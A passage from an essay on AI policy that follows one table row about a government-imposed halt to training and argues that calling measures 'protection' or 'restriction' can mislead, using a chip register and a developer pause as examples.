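| Legal halt to training | All developers and some researchers | New models and lines of research | Data centres, chips and researchers | Governments acting together | By agreement, but the delay can't be undone |

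For some of these entries, the label "protection" or "restriction" is a poor guide to how the measure affects people. Monitoring requests is protective, but it exposes more innocent people to a stranger's inspection than the EU's ban does. A developer's own pause counts as a restriction, yet it takes away nothing that anyone else had a right to, whereas the freelancer may lose a contract if a customer check excludes her.

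The distinction between restricting a technology and protecting against its misuse is also misleading when one measure makes another possible. A register of AI chips bans nothing and could help catch smugglers. But if a government later decided to halt training, it could also use the register to find where to send inspectors, and without it the halt might fail. Someone who supports the register only as protection should therefore ask what else officials may legally do with it, and whether using it to stop lawful work would require a new vote.
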